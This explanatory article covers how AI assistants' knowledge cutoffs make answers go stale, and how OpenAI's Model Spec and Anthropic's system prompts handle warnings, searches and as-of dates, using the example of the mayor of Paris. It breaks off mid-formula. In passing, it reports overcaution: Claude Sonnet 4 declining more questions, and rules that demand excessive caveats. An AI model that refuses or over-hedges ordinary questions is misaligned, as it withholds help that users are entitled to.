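# Knowledge cutoffs and time-sensitive facts: how accuracy rules for AI assistants treat answers that have gone out of date

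## Why can an answer be right when a model is trained and wrong when it is read?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions with a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. People go on using the model for months or years past that date, while officeholders and prices change and people die. A stale answer is one that was true at the cutoff but is false when somebody asks the question. Developers write rules for this case, under which the assistant should say how old its information is, warn that it may have changed, or search the web. They also pay people, or use other models, to grade the answers. These graders usually have current facts that the model could not have learned from its training text, and it is not obvious how they should grade a stale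 answer.

### How training fixes what a model knows

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model takes a passage of text, predicts the next token (roughly a short word or part of one), and compares its prediction with the token that follows. It then adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the true token slightly more probable next time. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to encode many facts about the world, because a model that puts "Anne Hidalgo" after "the mayor of Paris," predicts newspaper text better than one that does not. The model learns this fact from thousands of sentences, not from a dated record, and does not store it in any single place where an editor could correct it.

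A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes how the model answers. The developer then freezes the parameters and releases the model. Anthropic's *Models overview* (May 2026 version) describes every Claude model identifier as "a pinned snapshot". *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) notes that continuing to train very large models on each week's news is impractical and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model had learned before. Major updates are therefore rare, and a model usually keeps the same cutoff until a successor replaces it.

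A model also has no clock. Its parameters are the same on the day of release and a year later, and only the text it receives with the question differs. Without a date in that text, the model can only guess the date from its training data, all of which is old. Developers therefore often put the current date in the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. Of the models tested in *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), only ChatGPT and GPT-4 had access to the current date in April 2023.

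A system prompt can also supply news. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a weblog about language models, quoted a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026. The passage says that Anthropic suspended two other models in June under US export controls and restored them on 1 July, and that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Such a notice covers only one affair, so the assistant still lacks everything else that happened after May unless it can search.

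### The gap between cutoff and use

In November 2026 Anthropic listed a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives March 2026 for a model that Google documented in September.

How far such a model falls behind the world depends mostly on how long people keep using it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2026, its release date as 9 June 2026 and its earliest retirement date as 9 June 2027. Counting from 31 January, the gap was 129 days at release, a little over four months, and will be 494 days, about sixteen months, on the earliest retirement date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* puts the successor's cutoff in June 2026, its release on 1 September 2026 and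 its retirement no earlier than a year after that, so its gap is two months at release and at least fourteen at retirement. More recent training data shortens the gap at release, but the year of service still adds to it. Small, cheap models can lag further. Haiku 4.5, with a cutoff of February 2025, was still in Anthropic's comparison table when Fable 5.1 was the latest model, at least eighteen months after that cutoff.

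### Why a single date is too simple

These calculations use a single cutoff, with full knowledge before it and none after, but Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the training data cutoff is the end date of the wider range of text used in training. In the figures Anthropic gave in May 2026, the two dates were the same for some models and months apart for others.

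| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |

A likely reason for the lag is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the last months before any collection date are thinly covered. The training data cutoff and the reliable knowledge date are easily confused, and even Anthropic, which drew the distinction, has not always kept them apart. In 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 a single cutoff of March 2025, which it described as the date up to which their knowledge was most extensive and reliable. In the later listing, March is the training data cutoff and the reliable date is January. Anthropic's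 help page for ordinary users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives one date per model, which is the training data cutoff for Opus 4.6 but the reliable date for Sonnet 4.6.

Two dates may still not be enough. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash has updated information in some domains, but that its knowledge in others may stop at January 2025, fourteen months before the stated cutoff. Google DeepMind does not name the domains in the warning.

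Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, gave this unevenness a name and a measurement. A model's effective cutoff for a given source, in their definition, is the date of the version of that source which the model matches most closely. They estimated it with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a passage of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | all the tokens before it) ),

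so that a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the opening 512 tokens of every version through the model, dropped the most extreme 2.5 per cent of results at either end, and averaged the rest month by month. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff, though the low point is often a broad dip and they advise reading it as a spread of dates.

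For three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the low point fell in March 2020, as it should. RedPajama, a more recent family of open models, had a March 2023 copy in its training data but matched the Wikipedia of 2019 best. Cheng and colleagues traced such mismatches to two causes. One is that much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages issued in dated batches, and a batch from 2023 contains many pages that are years older. The other is that the software developers use to remove duplicates misses near-copies, so many slightly different old versions of an article remain beside the one new version. The makers of a model called FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still matched Wikipedia best at around January 2020 because other websites had reproduced the articles.

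When a fact has been true for many years and then changes, a model may still give the old answer even if its training cutoff falls well after the change. Hidalgo became mayor of Paris in 2014. Training text that ran to the summer of 2026 would contain twelve years of pages naming her as mayor and only a few months of pages naming her successor.

The models in *Dated Data* are now old, and perplexity measures familiarity with a page's wording, which is not quite the same as the ability to answer a question correctly. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities, so in practice it works only on open models. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked models 1,713 questions drawn from news reports of 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. Nobody could have answered these questions reliably before the news was reported. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct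 answer, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the scores dropped abruptly.

The drop for xAI's Grok-4 came in late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it came in September 2023, although the stated cutoff was July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops: its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps reflect separate phases of training. But the first drop may not be due only to missing knowledge, because Sonnet 4 also declined to answer more often after it (46.8 per cent of questions, up from 28.7), and a trained reluctance to answer would lower the score too. Asking a model for its own cutoff is also unreliable. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021.

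### Facts that move and facts that do not

A knowledge cutoff makes an answer wrong only if the fact has changed since. Vu and colleagues built a test called FreshQA around that difference, with 600 questions in four classes. Three classes are based on how often the answer changes. The answer to a never-changing question almost never changes (the breed of dog for which Queen Elizabeth II was famous), a slow-changing answer typically changes over several years (how many vehicle models Tesla offers), and a fast-changing one typically changes within a year or less (the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German prize for board games). The fourth class consists of false-premise questions, which assume something untrue, such as asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely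 to change more than once a week.

The classes describe how often answers usually change, but a particular answer may not follow the pattern. One of the never-changing examples is whether a 1927 novel by Virginia Woolf has entered the public domain in the United States. The answer will stay yes, but it became yes only in 2023, so a model with a 2021 cutoff would have learned the opposite. Questions can also change class. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when Vu and colleagues wrote, but would become a fast-changing question if he married again. Old knowledge can also be right by luck. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama series in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote, so a model trained in 2021 could name it correctly.

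### Rules, raters and reward

An accuracy rule is a written, checkable instruction on factual correctness that a developer trains an assistant to follow. "Be accurate" barely qualifies, because it doesn't cover what to do with a fact that was accurate in January but may not be now. A usable rule might require a search, an as-of date (when a claim was known to hold), or a staleness warning (a notice to the user that a particular claim may have changed since). The Opus 5 passage that Willison quoted is a small rule of this sort. It has Claude check for newer information when it can search, and otherwise send the user to Anthropic's site.

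Raters are people, or models standing in for people, who score answers for training or evaluation. They often work from a reference answer, which their instructions say to treat as correct. Raters who have one can be very consistent. When two of the FreshQA researchers independently marked the same 100 answers, they agreed on 99 per cent under a lenient scheme and 96 per cent under a strict one. The model that marked answers for Pęzik and colleagues agreed with two human annotators at 0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this consistency doesn't settle which date the reference answer should be correct for.

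A rating affects a model only after the developer turns it into a reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. In one common method, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then fits a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73 per cent. The assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant's parameters towards the answers that scored well. Where a reference answer exists, the developer can skip the comparisons and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Both methods reduce the judgement of an answer to a number, and a low number does not record whether the answer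 was never true or had merely gone out of date.

### The mayor and the computer scientist

Suppose an assistant's knowledge ends in January 2026 and someone asks it a question on 31 May 2026. This gap is ordinary, since Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 4.7, which has that cutoff, in late May. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026), a test of whether assistants with web access notice recent events, records two changes after that cutoff: Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026, and Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who invented the sorting method quicksort, died on 5 March.

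Hidalgo's departure was foreseeable well before January. France holds municipal elections every six years, the previous ones were in 2020, and Hidalgo had announced in November 2024 that she would not seek a third term. Almost all the risk of a change was therefore in March 2026, inside the gap. Averaging that risk over a twelve-year tenure makes "mayor of Paris" look like a slow-changing fact, with about a one in 36 chance of changing in any given four months, but this understates the risk for the four months that included the election. An assistant that had the current date could work out that somebody else was very probably mayor, although not necessarily who.

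Hoare was 92, so his death was not a remote possibility, but it was unscheduled and could not have been inferred from text written by January. The question of whether he is alive may also come up indirectly. Phukan and colleagues pair that plain question with a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to an anthology. The person making that request doesn't ask whether Hoare is alive, and an assistant relying on its knowledge from January could suggest him without a hint that anything needed checking.

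The plain question "Who is the mayor of Paris?", put to this assistant on 31 May, could draw at least five different replies:

1. The old name alone: "Anne Hidalgo."
2. The old name with an as-of date and a staleness warning: "As of January 2026 it was Anne Hidalgo, but an election was due in March, so this has probably changed."
3. An abstention, which declines to answer: "I don't know."
4. An invented successor, stated as fact: the name of somebody who has never held the office. Researchers call an invention of this kind a confabulation.
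5. The right name, found by search: the assistant looks the question up on the web and names the person who took over from Hidalgo.

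## What do published rules tell an assistant to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published instructions that would sort these five replies, though slightly differently. OpenAI's are part of a long document on how its models should behave in general. Anthropic's are a single paragraph near the end of the system prompt that its apps place before each conversation.

### OpenAI's accuracy rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the models behind ChatGPT and the company's other products should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, the assistant "should ensure that all factual claims about the world are correct". OpenAI does not specify as of what date they must be correct. An assistant whose knowledge ends in January cannot ensure that it names the right mayor of Paris in May, so on a strict reading, answering "Anne Hidalgo" without qualification breaks the rule, however well the model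 learned that name.

The text that follows is less strict. An assistant that lacks confidence in an answer should use a tool to gather more information, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. It should leave out doubtful details that the answer doesn't need and take particular care where a mistake could do serious harm. But all these steps apply only when the assistant has low confidence. A model trained on twelve years of pages naming Hidalgo will put a high probability on her name, and nothing in those pages indicates that the fact will soon be out of date.

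The Spec's "Express uncertainty" section partly closes this gap. It lists "outdated information" as a separate cause of uncertainty, arising from either the knowledge cutoff or "rapidly changing circumstances". The assistant therefore has a reason to doubt even a fact it recalls clearly. For such cases, OpenAI suggests phrases such as "If my information is up to date". The assistant should voice the doubt if it would, or should, influence what the user does.

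OpenAI gives each section of the Spec a level of authority, and the accuracy rule ranks above "Express uncertainty." The accuracy rule is a user-level default, which a user or developer can override only with an explicit instruction. "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the weakest level, which context alone can override. For example, if a developer's program asks for the mayor's name in a fixed data format with no other text, then under the Spec, the assistant should return exactly that, which leaves no place to warn that the name may be out of date.

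The honesty rules, by contrast, favor a caveat. They are also user-level, and they require the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge, especially where a reasonable user might find something "surprising or consequential". A name last known to be correct before an election would seem to qualify. OpenAI does not say how an assistant should reconcile the two when the requested format has no room for a caveat.

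### Paraguay and the Giants

The Spec's examples are more informative than its general wording because OpenAI marks sample replies as compliant or as violations. In one, a user asks for Paraguay's population. The compliant reply comes after a web search and gives approximately 6,972,807 as of 8 January 2025, citing the statistics website Worldometer and United Nations data. The violation gives the population as "currently 6,109,644, according to the 2022 national census", and OpenAI comments, "Knowledge is likely out of date".

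That comment can be read in two ways. The fault may be the word "currently", which turns a census result into a claim about today. Without it, the sentence is true and will stay true. Or the fault may be that the assistant relied on old knowledge when it could have searched, in which case rewording the answer would not have fixed it. The second reading fits slightly better, since OpenAI criticises the knowledge and not the phrasing.

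The figures make this an odd example of a fact going out of date. The number in the compliant reply is 14 per cent higher than the census number, far more than a population normally grows in two or three years. Most of the gap must therefore come from the difference between a census count and an estimate based on UN data. The compliant reply also gives a seven-digit figure, although in the same part of the Spec OpenAI recommends round numbers for uncertain quantities.

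In another example the user asks, "Who's on the roster of the giants?" Several teams have that name, so one compliant reply asks which team the user means. Another compliant reply lists the San Francisco Giants' players "As of August 2023", because the assistant has a memory of earlier conversations in which the user seemed to be a San Francisco fan. The violating reply gives nearly the same list with the same date but without that memory, and OpenAI objects to it as a guess without context.

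The Giants example is therefore about ambiguity, and the date doesn't affect either verdict. Even so, OpenAI accepted an answer that was more than two years old by October 2025 and came with no search or warning, on a subject that changes much faster than a national population. This is consistent with the Paraguay example only if the Paraguay reply's main fault was the word "currently" and an as-of date is enough to correct it. If the fault was the failure to search, the Giants reply has the same fault.

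OpenAI most likely wrote each example to illustrate one principle and did not check it against the others. But raters tend to use examples as precedents, so two raters could disagree about an answer like "As of January 2026, the mayor of Paris is Anne Hidalgo". One could pass it by analogy with the Giants example, and another could fail it by analogy with the Paraguay example.

A third example falls directly under the accuracy rule. A user asks for the top three political issues facing the United States "today", and the assistant searches the web and opens its answer with "As of January 2025". OpenAI has the assistant date even a fresh answer, which is sensible because that answer will also go out of date. OpenAI does not include a sample violation for this question or a version for an assistant that cannot search.

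One of OpenAI's examples of a compliant reply contains a small mistake of the kind these rules are meant to prevent. A user asks why one made-up company wants to buy another. The assistant gives some possible reasons and adds that "as of now" neither company has officially confirmed anything. The example doesn't indicate that the assistant searched, and an assistant working from memory can know only that it had seen no confirmation by its cutoff.

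### What changed in August 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision mostly concerned teenage users. The revision of 18 August 2026 is more relevant to stale answers. It clarifies how an assistant should handle "false or unsupported premises", adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and removes outdated guidance for older models that answer without first reasoning step by step. The release note lists these topics but doesn't quote the new wording, so some of the October text may no longer apply.

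The distinction between a false premise and an unsupported one matters a good deal after a cutoff. A user might ask in May, "Now that Hidalgo has left office, what will happen to her cycling policy?" The premise is true, but nothing in the training data of a model with a January cutoff supports it, and an assistant that treated it as false would correct a user who was right. An assistant could just as easily accept the false premise in "What did Mayor Hidalgo announce this week?", asked the same month, because that premise agrees with the training data.

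### How Anthropic handles the cutoff

Anthropic's *System Prompts* collects the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, appears in English on a German page of the company's documentation, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It states that Claude's reliable knowledge ends at the end of June 2026, and it instructs Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would if talking to someone from the present date, which the software fills in.

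This instruction is better than it may look. Somebody who followed the news until January 2026 and then heard nothing until 31 May would remember that Paris was due to vote in March, so they would not simply name Hidalgo as mayor. They would also hesitate before suggesting a 92-year-old man for new work. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains the same instruction with January 2026 as the date, so it applies to the assistant in the running example.

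Anthropic's more specific instructions cover three situations. When asked about current news, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated, and point to web search. When asked about events that may have happened after the cutoff, Claude often cannot know whether they did and should say so. When a user asserts that something has happened since the cutoff, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" the claim unless it can check by searching.

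If a user mentions that Tony Hoare died in March, a Claude model with a January cutoff and no search should neither dispute nor confirm it. This protects the user from stubborn denial of a real event and from easy agreement with an invented one. The drawback is that a user who has stated a plain fact gets a non-committal reply.

In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to say so when it gives a name, figure or web address it can't verify, and to say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. That rules out making up a successor to Hidalgo. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) lacks these sentences, even in the 9 November version, which is two months newer than the Fable 5.1 prompt. The rest of the Opus 5 paragraph is the same, with the end of May 2026 as the cutoff.

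Taken literally, the last sentence of the paragraph would require a warning wherever Claude's knowledge "could be superseded", which includes every price, every record and every living person. Yet Anthropic also tells Claude to mention the cutoff only when relevant, and elsewhere in the prompt to keep caveats brief. Claude has to balance these instructions itself. The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 called for more warnings. In it, Anthropic told Claude to flag anything it was not "absolutely certain" about. Anthropic had removed the word "absolutely" by November.

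OpenAI also listed fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements when it updated GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, in March 2026.

### An instruction to search first

All of these Claude prompts let the assistant answer from memory and then recommend a search. A stricter instruction appears in *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial page that compares purported leaks of Claude prompts from March and April 2026. The copy dated 17 April opens with a section requiring Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world. The section says that answers about who holds a role, what something costs and whether a law still applies "cannot come from training data", and that confidence "is not an excuse to skip search".

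The instruction tells Claude to search "instead of answering from its priors and offering to check". The official paragraph on the cutoff more or less prescribes the reverse order for officeholders, with Claude answering and then pointing to search. Searching first also avoids the weakness in OpenAI's remedies, which depend on the model's own confidence, because the model has to look up Hidalgo even if it is certain about her.

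It is less certain that Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 this instruction. Anthropic has published texts for the model dated 16 April and 9 November 2026, and neither contains it. But there are two reasons to take the leaked copy seriously.

One reason to think the leaked copy is genuine is that it contains other sections that were missing from the official April text but were added later. The official November prompt includes, word for word, the leaked April copy's short statement that Claude "defaults to helping", along with a condensed version of its section on finding hidden tools. A forger could hardly have guessed these passages half a year ahead.

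The other is that Anthropic doesn't publish everything the model receives. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the official texts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. Later in the year he asked Fable 5.1 about an instruction that he couldn't find in its published prompt. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) quotes its reply that guidelines on web search, among others, arrive in separate blocks depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits with the leaked section's opening sentence, which states that Claude has the search tool. Anthropic probably added the section only to conversations where search was on.

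Anthropic does publish one narrow rule that puts searching first. When a user says that an over-the-counter medicine is for a child, the November prompt in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* tells Claude to look up the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If Claude can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory and should refer the person to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic says a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. The rule is therefore stricter than the one for officeholders, which accepts an old answer with a warning.

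### Facts supplied by prompt

A developer can also put a missing fact in the prompt. The notice about export controls in the Opus 5 prompt is the most elaborate example. Willison's quotation shows that it was in place by 9 August, and Anthropic's 9 November version of the prompt still includes it.

The suspension came after the model's cutoff, so under the general rule Claude could neither confirm nor deny it. The notice makes an exception, under which Claude should confirm the events accurately and not deny that the suspension happened. The notice also includes a warning that it may itself be out of date.

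An older patch, in the prompt for Opus 4.6, stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that without this statement the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its knowledge cutoff and because its training data included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

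But the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had reliable knowledge up to May 2025, four months after the inauguration. Either the statement was left over from the prompts of older models, or the model's effective cutoff on this subject was earlier than its stated one. The second would not be surprising, because training data contains relatively little text about the last months before a cutoff.

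The line about eating disorders seems meant to correct old knowledge of this second kind. Anthropic has Claude refer people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helpline, which has closed permanently. The same line was already in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompt dated 17 February 2026, so the helpline closed at least three months before Opus 5's cutoff and four months before Fable 5.1's. Both models could have learned of the closure in training, but presumably many more pages recommend the old helpline than report its closure, as with Hidalgo and her successor.

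Corrections in the prompt can also go out of date, and the instruction about the helpline includes no warning that it might. If the Alliance's number changed, Claude would keep recommending the old one, as its developer instructed, until someone at Anthropic edited the prompt.

Part of the Opus 5 prompt already looks out of date. Anthropic sends some questions meant for the Fable models to Opus 5 for safety reasons, and the prompt warns that users may be confused because "it's very recent!" That remark was still there on 9 November, five months after Fable 5 launched. Anthropic had updated the sentence just before it since the 30 October version, adding Fable 5.2 to the list of models, but kept the remark.

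The same notice gives Claude a passage to quote from the announcement of Fable 5. In that passage, the redirected questions go to Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic named Claude Opus 4.8 in the announcement itself. Someone evidently updated the name to keep the statement current. Unless Anthropic also changed the announcement, Claude may now present as a quotation something the company did not write. Keeping the original wording and adding an as-of date would have avoided both the outdated claim and the misquotation.

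Anthropic carefully updates some of these facts. In April its prompt described Opus 4.7 as its most advanced model. By November Anthropic had changed the prompt to say the model was "from an earlier generation" and to list the newer ones. But this works only for the few facts that someone at the company monitors, and those are unlikely to include facts about Tony Hoare.

### Rules for training and rules for deployment

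OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts reach the model in different ways. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the same month, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow it. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec's principles, and acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect them. A rule learned this way is stored in the model's parameters, so it stays with the model wherever it is used, but the developer has to train the model again to change it.

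Anthropic can change a system prompt in an afternoon, but it notes that its published prompts do not apply to the API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. There the same model receives no date, no paragraph on its cutoff and no corrected helpline unless the other company provides them. Without them, how the model handles outdated facts depends on its training.

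DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot, in 2022, and OpenAI followed with the first Model Spec in May 2024. Sparrow could run a Google search and show its evidence beside the answer. DeepMind asked raters whether a given reply broke one particular rule, then trained a model on their judgements to supply part of Sparrow's reward. Asking about one rule at a time gives the rater a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot pretended to be human. Whether all the factual claims are correct is a much broader question, because the rater has to decide which date to judge them by.

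### The rules compared

The table applies the main texts to an assistant with a January 2026 cutoff. The last column is an interpretation, since none of the texts mentions Paris.

| Text | If the assistant can search | If it cannot search | "Who is the mayor of Paris?" on 31 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, October 2025 (OpenAI) | Search when not confident; the examples then give an as-of date | Hedge, or explain that no confident answer is possible | The new mayor's name after a search; otherwise Hidalgo's with a stated doubt |
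| Cutoff paragraph for Opus 4.7, November 2026 (Anthropic) | No explicit duty to search | Give the latest known information, warn that it may be outdated, point to search | Hidalgo's name with a staleness warning |
| Search-first section, April 2026 (*Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*) | Search before every factual question about the present | Does not apply | The new mayor's name |
| Children's medicine rule for Opus 5, November 2026 (Anthropic) | Find the label and confirm it | Give no figure from memory; refer the person elsewhere | Does not apply; the same approach would give an abstention |

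None of the rules permits an assistant to give the old name alone or invent a successor, but they differ over what should accompany the old name. In OpenAI's examples the assistant attaches an as-of date, and in the Giants reply it adds no warning. Anthropic requires a warning but no date. An answer with only a date, such as "As of January 2026, Anne Hidalgo", leaves the user to work out that an election has happened since. If the answer is "Anne Hidalgo, though this may be outdated", the user cannot tell whether the information is a month or three years old. Including both would satisfy either company and add only a few words.

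The rules give less help with Tony Hoare. If a user asks whether he is alive, the search-first section clearly applies, and under Anthropic's ordinary paragraph Claude would admit that it can't know what has happened since January. But the user who wants names for a new foreword is asking for suggestions rather than a current fact, so a search-first rule might never apply. OpenAI's accuracy rule covers the request only if recommending Hoare counts as claiming that he is alive. Anthropic's very broad sentence about knowledge that could be superseded does cover it, but would also require a warning about every other living person on the list.

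## When should an answer say that it may be out of date?

Anthropic's broadest instruction requires too many warnings, OpenAI's accuracy rule requires too few, and two raters could easily disagree about whether a reply had followed either one. To be checkable, a rule must state exactly when a warning is required, what it must include at minimum, where it should appear and which answers are exempt.

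### Forms of warning

On 31 May, a user asks the assistant whose knowledge ends in January 2026, "Who is the mayor of Paris?" The replies below differ in how much work they leave to the user.

| Form | Example | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "Anne Hidalgo. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." | Which part of the reply is doubtful, and why |
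| Bare cutoff date | "Anne Hidalgo. My knowledge ends in January 2026." | Whether this fact is of a kind that changes |
| As-of date on the claim | "In January 2026 the mayor was Anne Hidalgo." | Whether anything has happened since January |
| Named change | "In January 2026 it was Anne Hidalgo, but Paris was due to vote in March and she was not standing, so there is probably a new mayor." | The new mayor's name |

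A rater can easily check for a blanket disclaimer, but its presence shows little, because the same words would appear under the boiling point of water. An as-of date is more useful, but it is also a factual claim that can be wrong. If Paris had changed its mayor in November 2025 and the model had missed the news, "In January 2026 the mayor was Anne Hidalgo" would be false, not just out of date. An answer therefore shouldn't use the model's stated cutoff as its as-of date if the model's effective cutoff for that subject is earlier, as Google DeepMind warns it may be for parts of Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge. It should give the last date for which the model has evidence, if the model can tell when that was.

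An assistant that names a likely change has to discuss the months after its cutoff without pretending to know what happened in them. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) offers a usable rule in its instructions for a model that criticises other models' answers. An answer may mention that an event was scheduled, planned or expected, if people could have known that before the cutoff, but it may not present the event as having happened. The instructions are meant to stop models from using later knowledge when they reason as of an earlier date, but the rule also works here. An assistant with a January cutoff could say "Paris was due to vote in March" but not "Paris voted in March", which would be a guess even though Paris did vote.

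### A simple model of ageing

Suppose facts of a certain kind last m months on average, and the risk of a change is the same every month, however long the fact has already held. Over a very short interval dt, the chance that the fact survives is 1 − dt/m. Multiplying these chances together over t months gives exp(−t/m), so

chance that the fact has changed after t months = 1 − exp(−t/m).

Four months after the cutoff, the chance that an office held for 72 months on average has changed hands is 1 − exp(−4/72), or about 5 per cent. For a price that lasts six months on average, the chance of a change is 1 − exp(−4/6), or about 49 per cent. The assistant would therefore name the right officeholder about 19 times in 20 but quote the right price only about half the time.

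These chances grow for as long as the model stays in service. Claude Fable 5 will be about sixteen months past its cutoff on its earliest retirement date, when the chances will be 20 per cent for the office and 93 per cent for the price. A developer therefore can't make a permanent list of the kinds of fact that need a warning, and the assistant needs today's date to decide when to give one. If warnings should begin once the chance reaches a threshold p, solving the formula for t gives a starting age of −m × ln(1 − p). With a threshold of 10 per cent, warnings would begin after seven and a half months for the office and after nineteen days for the price.

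### Why the formula fails for the mayor

The formula gives a 5 per cent chance that Paris had a new mayor by 31 May, although the coming election and Hidalgo's decision not to stand had made a change almost certain. The error comes from assuming that a change is equally likely every month, when mayors usually change around elections.

The formula can also overestimate the chance that an answer is out of date. An assistant whose knowledge ends in June 2026 should know the new mayor. Fourteen months later, the formula gives an 18 per cent chance of another change, but the next regular election is not until 2032, so only a death, a resignation or some other unexpected event could make the answer out of date. Averaged over a whole term, the formula is about right, but its estimate is badly wrong in the weeks around an election and too high nearly all the rest of the time.

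Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, proposed a simpler test with the same weakness. A system should lower its confidence in an answer when more time has passed since training than such a fact usually lasts. Four months is much less than 72 months, so the test would not lower confidence in the answer "Hidalgo". Zhang and Choi point out that a full version would also use the date on which the answer became true, which they left out for simplicity. In the mayor's case, that date matters most, because a six-year term that began in 2020 ends in 2026.

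They also tested how much it would help to know exactly which answers had changed. They set a confidence threshold above which one question-answering model was right 55 per cent of the time, judged by the answers of 2018. Accuracy above the same threshold fell to 27 per cent when judged by the answers of 2021. It recovered to 48 per cent when they set the model's confidence to zero for every answer that had changed. The model is old, but the result suggests that most of the drop came from changed facts that nobody had flagged. No real system has a perfect list of those changes.

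The first test for whether an answer needs a warning should be whether the fact was due to change on a date between the cutoff and the question date. Such dates include elections, ends of terms, new tax years, expiring contracts and annual prizes, and a rater can look them up without access to the model's probabilities. The formula is then a fallback for unscheduled changes such as resignations and price rises.

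Even an unscheduled risk can vary widely within one class of facts. In life tables, a 92-year-old man has roughly a one in five risk of dying within a year, or about 7 per cent over four months. For a 40-year-old, the four-month risk is below one in a thousand. A rule that treated "is this person alive?" as one kind of fact, with one value of m, would warn far too often about young people and too rarely about people as old as Tony Hoare.

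### Would the user do anything differently?

A high chance that a fact has changed is not enough to justify a warning. If someone asks in May which song was top of the charts at the assistant's cutoff, the charts will certainly have changed, but the answer is still right. And some out-of-date answers do no harm. Under the test in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant should voice a doubt if doing so "would (or should)" influence what the user does. The assistant should consider how uncertain it is and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be, from embarrassment to large financial losses or physical harm.

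The words in brackets matter to a rater, who cannot see what the user did next. If the test were only what the user *would* do, an answer to someone who ignores every warning would never need one. "Should" lets the rater ask what a sensible person in the user's position would do if they knew the answer might be old.

OpenAI doesn't put the test into numbers, but its two factors fit a simple inequality. A warning is worth giving when

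p × r × L > c,

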